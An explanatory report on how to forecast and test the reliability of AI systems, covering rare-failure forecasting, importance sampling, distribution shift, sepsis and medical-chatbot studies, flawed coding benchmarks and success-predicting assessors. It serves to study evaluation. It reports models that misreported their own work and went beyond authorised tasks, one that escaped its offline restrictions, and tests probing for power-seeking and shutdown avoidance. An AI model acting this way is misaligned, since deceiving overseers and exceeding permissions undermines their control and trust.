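The system may change more than anything else. Strictly, each edit to the instructions and each new underlying model resets the count of clean conversations to zero, unless someone can show that the change could not have affected the failure in question. If something changes every month, each version handles about 83,000 conversations, and a month without failures rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 28,000. Even after thirty years, no single version would have handled the 30 million conversations the company needs for the ruinous failure.

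### Measuring how close a query came

A record without failures doesn't show which successes nearly went wrong. A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same query safely one time and harmfully the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

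*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses these near misses to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a given behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can get its probability directly from the model.

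The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. With 1,000 test queries, the tester can estimate *Q*(100) and, roughly, *Q*(1,000), but the company wants to know *Q*(100,000). Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The score rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so any forecast on this scale converts back into a valid probability.

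They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a level falls in a straight line as the level rises. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

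log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They have no proof that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Their motivation is partly an analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training, so the evidence for the line has to come from how well it forecasts.

To extend the line, note that one query in *n* scores above the level ψ(*n*), so *S*(ψ(*n*)) = 1/*n*. Substituting this gives

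−log *n* = *a*ψ(*n*) + *b*, and therefore ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* instead of log *n* + *b*, but the minus sign does not follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here. The last step turns the score back into a probability, *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

Suppose that the behaviour is promising a forbidden refund. One test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, the line here goes through these two points instead of ten. The value of −log *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 when queries become ten times rarer. A straight line in the score means that it keeps shrinking by that factor:

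| One query in | −log *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

So the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the forbidden promise about 13 percent of the time. In this example, *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −15.58. With the same values, the misprinted formula would have given 99 percent.

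The same line implies that about one query in 47 million should get the promise at least half the time. Jones and colleagues would call this the behaviour's frequency at a threshold of 50 percent. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once. This can be high even if no query is dangerous by itself. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the promise, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

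### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model that had not been trained to refuse such requests wrote 100,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used the method to forecast, from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The behaviour was usually the output of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because calculating its probability takes little computation.

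These worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so the method occasionally produces very bad forecasts. Larger test sets improved accuracy, and 86 percent of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

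As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve (a log-normal model) to all the scores, so ordinary queries determined most of the fit. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line. Underestimates matter more here because they falsely reassure developers. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many queries would cross a threshold, where the straight line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline by more than three.

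A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful output, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that would indicate harmful information. Their forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that no further query would be worse than the worst one tested gave an error of about a factor of three.

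They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any set led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

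### Getting the probabilities more cheaply

To estimate an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample answers from that version. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

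Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each harmful answer. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore 250/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would probably have contained no harmful ones. In tests on models with up to about 14 billion weights, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting its model does not have.

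They also found that a query's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One request to Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting one, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 19 percent chance. A tester who tries only one wording of each request could miss most of the danger.

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies the related problem of estimating how often a randomly drawn input will make a model produce one particular word, if the model always chooses its most likely next word. It compares importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that trigger the word, with extrapolation from the model's internal scores. On small models, importance sampling had the lower average error. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the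 rarest outputs the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. To address this, it splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance.

### When the test contains no dangerous queries

Measuring each query more accurately does not help if the test set lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection, measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

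They separate three causes of error. The first is chance variation in which queries end up in the test set. When the ten scores are plotted in the usual way, this tends to make forecasts slightly too high, which fits the tendency to overestimate in Jones and colleagues' results. The second is that the true relationship may curve away from the line in either direction. The third is a rare kind of query that appears in use but not in the test, which makes the forecast too low. Drawing the line differently cannot remove this last error if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones.

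Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that a forecast from a small set of queries correctly predicts the worst results in a larger set. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks much less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because without one the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The model had become easier to predict partly by becoming less safe. They have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion weights.

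For the support assistant, the straight-line forecast could help with wrong promises, because the company can describe that failure and recognise it in an answer. The forecast would estimate how bad the worst query will be and how common bad queries are. It cannot predict a failure that nobody has described, because there would be nothing to count. The published tests cover single replies, whereas the assistant holds long conversations and looks things up in a database. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would take four.

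The method also assumes, as the rule of three does, that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing them from past usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people put new models to new uses.

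## Why test results may not carry over to real use

A company tests an assistant before release to learn how it will behave afterwards. Running more test conversations reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help if the test measures the wrong thing or if its inputs differ from what customers write.

### What a test measures and what it resembles

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark, or standard test, for intelligence. If the benchmark has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. Otherwise, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. A test is representative if its inputs resemble those the system will receive in use.

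A test can use representative inputs without measuring what it is meant to measure, and vice versa. Suppose the company wants to know how accurately the assistant answers questions about refunds. It could draw 1,000 customer messages at random, have the assistant answer them, and ask people how satisfied they would be with each reply. The messages are representative, but the average rating doesn't measure accuracy, because people would rate a false promise of a refund highly. Alternatively, employees could write 1,000 questions and check each answer against the refund policy. That measures accuracy, but the questions aren't representative. Employees know the policy, so they tend to mention the order date and the reason for the return, whereas a customer may write only "can i send this back".

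The company could combine the better part of each test by checking replies to real messages against the policy. Even then, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Real messages also go out of date as the seasons change. This creates a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a test and those in use. The shift can cause failures if the model's rule only happens to work on the test, but a model that has learned the right rule will keep applying it to unfamiliar inputs.

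D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but can behave very differently in use. They call this underspecification, because the data and the procedure do not settle which model the developer gets. Even the random numbers at the start of training can decide it. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable, and testers may be unable to tell which sort they have.

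Suppose customers have 30 days from the purchase to return an item, except that for Christmas gifts the 30 days start on 25 December. Model A has learned both rules, while model B always counts from the purchase. The company tests them on 2,000 summer conversations about returns, and each gives a wrong answer in 20, or 1 percent. In January, gifts make up 20 percent of these conversations. Model A is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but model B is wrong about 30 percent of the gifts, so its failure rate is

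0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%.

In 10,000 January conversations about returns, A makes 100 mistakes and B makes 680. Testing on more summer conversations, however many, would not have shown that A was better, because the two models differ only on inputs that do not occur in summer.

Even if the test includes some gift returns, the company can miss the difference by looking only at the total error rate. Suppose gifts make up 2 percent of the test, and B is wrong in 30 percent of those conversations and 0.4 percent of the others. B's total error rate is then 0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 30%, which is again about 1 percent. Scoring gifts and other returns separately would reveal the problem, since B would get about 12 of the 40 gift conversations wrong. But the company will only split the results this way if it already suspects that gifts matter.

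### A sepsis warning that varied by hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff which patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is part of the medical-records software that the company Epic sells to hospitals, and it was already widely used when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it did much worse on their patients than Epic's own figures had suggested.

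The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between those studies' results was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures where in that range its own result would fall.

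Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but results still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many alarms, a large share of which were false.

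A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms because most patients do not get sepsis. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 40 develop sepsis. If a model catches 32 of them and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the other 960, it gives 128 alarms, of which 96 are false. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false, which the AUROC does not measure. The four-system study advises each hospital to check the model on its own patients.

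### When the user is part of the system

The sepsis model reads its inputs from hospital records, but how well a chatbot works depends on what people choose to tell it and what they do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for large language models (LLMs).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best for each. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight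 to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 answers.

The models did better alone than participants did when using them. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing.

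The transcripts show where the relevant conditions got lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the share fell by about 26 percentage points between the first row and the second, and by at least another 34 between the second and the third. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when tested alone and the strongest in conversation, though the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

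Part of the first loss came from what participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the first participant wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the second of a "terrible" one.

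The second loss arose because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, which is only a little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20 percent. The exam may well be a valid test of medical knowledge, but a lack of such knowledge was not the cause of the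 participants' low scores.

The researchers then replaced each participant with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. The simulated patients and the human participants also differed in which combinations led them to name a relevant condition more often.

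Participants in the experiment asked about made-up symptoms, and Ethan Goh of Stanford points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may ask differently about their own. The control group had made-up symptoms too, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the percentages. The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told reporters that current models are significantly better at health questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

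### What newer models have and have not been tested on

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with newer models and members of the public. Researchers have mostly tested newer models on written cases instead. Newsmax reports that the team plans similar studies in other countries and languages.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers tested it on 60 cases under 16 sets of circumstances. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of emergencies overall. For impending respiratory failure, for example, it advised an examination within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms. *ChatGPT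 Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found that newer ones were no better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5, a more recent model, did best, but all three made major safety errors.

Testing a model on complete written cases leaves out much of what a doctor does, because the tester has already gathered the information the model needs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and what a model needs to know. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final one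 in 66 cases.

Bad results on written cases are more informative than good ones. If a model misjudges an emergency that a clinician has described in full, it is unlikely to do better with a frightened patient's description. A model that judges the emergency correctly may still fail in real use, because the patient may not mention the decisive symptom.

### Benchmarks with broken tasks

That reasoning assumes that a failed test reflects a real failure, but the test itself may be at fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and developers began to report their scores on it routinely.

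OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Most often, the tests required details that were not in the description, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features missing from the description. In one case, the tests covered three faults in a mathematical function when the description covered only one.

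About 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If the rest are sound, a model that solves all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. The best score had already reached 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real progress.

A model could still score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning drew on knowledge of the finished software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Such a score is weak evidence of how the model will handle a company's private code, which it has never seen.

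OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. In separate reviews, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the set is broken.

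Some of these tasks reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones because their tests check too little. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Because these errors can raise or lower a score, adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but the first audit lists individual problems that outsiders can inspect. *Measuring what Matters* suggests that the difficulty extends beyond programming. It reviews 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences, calls for better ways to establish that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), and offers a checklist. All these faults can arise even when nobody is trying to game a leaderboard.

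### When a test stops a release

Tests do sometimes give warnings that developers act on. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

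These tests seem to have come close to the behaviour that worried OpenAI. They showed that the model can overstep its permission, but not how often it would have done so with customers. Releasing the model would have been the most direct way to find out, but OpenAI withheld it, so there will be no failure rate in use to compare with the forecast. The public would have seen the same outcome even if the tests had greatly exaggerated the danger.

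The gap remains even if a developer makes many such decisions. Suppose it tests 20 models, withholds the five with the worst results, and later finds that three of the 15 it released cause serious trouble. It then knows that three of the 15 passes were misleading, but not how many of the five models it withheld would have caused trouble. If all five would have, the tests caught five of the eight dangerous models. If none would have, the tests missed all three dangerous models and delayed five harmless ones.

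Other incidents make the forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra more plausible but don't confirm it. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was still in training and supposed to work offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's models can evidently exceed their limits outside a safety test, but this is little evidence of how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have done so while working for customers.

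The models that OpenAI does release could provide better evidence. If those that overstep more often in tests also overstep more often in real use, the tests at least rank models correctly, and a poor result for an unreleased model deserves more weight. A limited trial of the withheld model would provide more direct evidence, although a few carefully chosen users under close supervision would not be representative either.

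OpenAI could justify its decision without being sure of the forecast. If a delay costs $10 million and a serious failure would cost $500 million, waiting is worthwhile if it prevents a failure with more than a 2 percent chance of happening. If the chance is 10 percent, the company should wait, even though the release would probably go well.

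## Predicting which individual cases will go wrong

OpenAI had to decide once whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company with a released system must decide thousands of times a day whether to trust an answer or have a person check it. The system's overall failure rate doesn't help with these decisions because it is the same for every case.

### Two assistants that are right nine times in ten

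Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions about returns and get 100 wrong. The first fails on every question about a gift and on nothing else. The second fails at random, and nothing in the question or the answer hints at a mistake. The company's staff can handle 100 of the questions. If they take the gift questions from the first assistant, no customer receives a wrong answer. With the second, they can only pick 100 questions at random, which prevents about 10 mistakes and leaves about 90. To prevent them all, staff would have to handle all 1,000 questions, so the assistant would save them no work.

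The first assistant is far more useful, but only once somebody has noticed the pattern. Its failure rate depends on how many customers ask about gifts, so it is harder to forecast than the second assistant's, which stays at 10 percent. It can therefore be easy to predict how often a system will fail but impossible to predict when, or the other way round.

Predicting which cases will go wrong matters more when nobody checks the output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still help a programmer who reviews its work. If the same agent issues refunds without review, each failure reaches a customer.

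### Handing over the doubtful cases

Most systems fall between the two assistants because their failures are partly predictable. The company can then give each answer a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the answer is right. Under selective prediction, the system answers only when the score reaches a threshold, and a person handles the rest.

The scores need calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. They discriminate when right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The AUROC from the sepsis studies can measure discrimination here too, as the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. An assistant that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly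 calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for choosing which answers to check.

Here is an invented assistant with calibrated scores that is also wrong 100 times in 1,000:

| Confidence | Answers with this confidence | Of these, wrong | Answers sent if this is the threshold | Of these, wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% |
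| 90% | 100 | 10 | 800 | 25 | 3.1% |
| 75% | 100 | 25 | 900 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

Handing staff the 100 cases with the lowest confidence removes half of the errors. The returns diminish after that. Raising the confidence threshold from 95 to 99 percent sends staff another 200 cases and removes 10 more errors.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a person can answer correctly at cost *h*, a wrong answer costs *L*, and the assistant's confidence is *c*, then handing over is cheaper when (1 − *c*)*L* > *h*, or

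*c* < 1 − *h*/*L*.

With *h* = $6 and *L* = $60, the threshold is 90 percent. The company pays $1,200 for staff and $1,500 for the remaining errors, or $2,700 in total. It would pay $6,000 if either the assistant or the staff answered everything. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, like the wrong promises described earlier, the threshold rises to 99.88 percent. By the rule of three, the company would need about 2,500 answers at that confidence, all correct, to show that they really are that reliable.

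All of this depends on calibration. If the answers with 99 percent confidence were right only 90 percent of the time, those 500 would contain 50 errors instead of 5, and the company would send all 50. Calibration can also fail after a distribution shift, so scores that match accuracy in summer may not match it in January.

### Doubt that more data would remove

A confidence of 50 percent can have two causes. The assistant may have seen very few questions about returning engraved jewellery, in which case a few hundred examples with correct answers would help. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Or a customer may have written only "can i send this back", when half of the customers who write that are within the 30-day return period and half are not. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more data of the same kind would only confirm the 50 percent.

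More training data helps with the jewellery, while asking for the order date helps with the vague message. So aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only if no more information about the case can be gathered. The company can get a rough idea of which kind of uncertainty it faces by training several models on different samples of past conversations. More data would probably help if the models' predictions for a case differ, but if they are all 50 percent, the case is probably missing information.

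### Models that predict another model's success

The confidence score can also come from an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether another system will succeed on a given input. To build one, the company could run the assistant on several thousand past questions, have people mark the answers right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict the mark from the question.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that an assessor can give its estimate before the system runs. A team that uses language models to tidy data could have an assessor send each item to the cheapest model likely to get it right, and hold back items that no model is likely to handle. The paper argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, and that buyers should judge a system together with its assessor. On that view, an assistant that is right 88 percent of the time and fails in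 recognisable ways can be a better purchase than one that is right 90 percent of the time but fails at random.

Assessors often learn the wrong clues. One that reads the text of a question may learn that the word "gift" predicts failure, which doesn't help when a question about a gift says "my aunt bought me this" instead. Such clues tend to stop working when the questions change.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

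In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to give assessors more durable clues. They rate each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth number gives the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

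Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a written rubric describes every level with three examples. One example uses a well-known puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues left a proper calibration of the levels for later. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses this by estimating what share of the world's population would get each question right.

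Rating questions by hand is slow, so the researchers used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Before the discussion, the researchers' agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

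The next step is to measure a model's abilities on the same scales. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, so that this demand is likely to decide the result. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the demand and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. The number *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. If *k* were 1.5 (an assumed value), it would succeed on about 88 percent of questions at level 3 and 26 percent at level 5.

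An ability describes the model more directly than an average score does, because the average also depends on the mix of questions in the test. Llama answered 62 percent of those science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times in the test would lower its average to below 40 percent, while Llama's ability would still be 4.3.

Comparing a model's profile of 18 abilities with a question's demands gives a rough forecast of whether the model will answer it correctly. A small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5 percent of the set right. On the hard version of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3 percent right.

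For precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train an assessor for each model. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

### How well the ratings predict

The researchers compared this assessor with two that work from the question's text. One is a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, and the other is a random forest that receives the average of the question's word embeddings. They tested all three on new questions from tasks in the training data, on new tasks, and on entirely new benchmarks.

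Besides the AUROC, they report the expected calibration error. This sorts the forecasts into ten bands by stated probability and averages the gaps between forecast and outcome:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |success rate in band *b* − average forecast in band *b*|,

where *n*_b is the number of forecasts in the band and *N* the total. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the figures for each model in a preprint with the same title. These are the averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

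| Assessor uses | Familiar tasks: AUROC (ECE) | New tasks: AUROC (ECE) | New benchmarks: AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Text, fine-tuned language model | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Text, averaged word codes | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings is no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures. It is better calibrated, though, and trains in about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the fine-tuned model. On new benchmarks, it is better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures and is also better calibrated, while the predictor based on averaged word codes does slightly worse than guessing.

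The invented assistant with five levels of confidence has an AUROC of 0.87, counting ties as half. That is somewhat better than the average assessor here, yet half of the errors remain after staff take over a tenth of the cases. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about one time in four.

On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models, which still succeed fairly often at level 5. If they are right, adding harder questions should solve the problem, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet shown that it does. Today's models are also stronger than any of the 15.

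The study's questions were also tidier than those a company receives. The researchers chose tasks with objective answers and dropped questions that looked faulty or on which two automatic graders disagreed, leaving 16,108 of 21,996. That is reasonable for testing a method, but the support assistant can't drop confusing conversations, which probably cause a good share of its failures.

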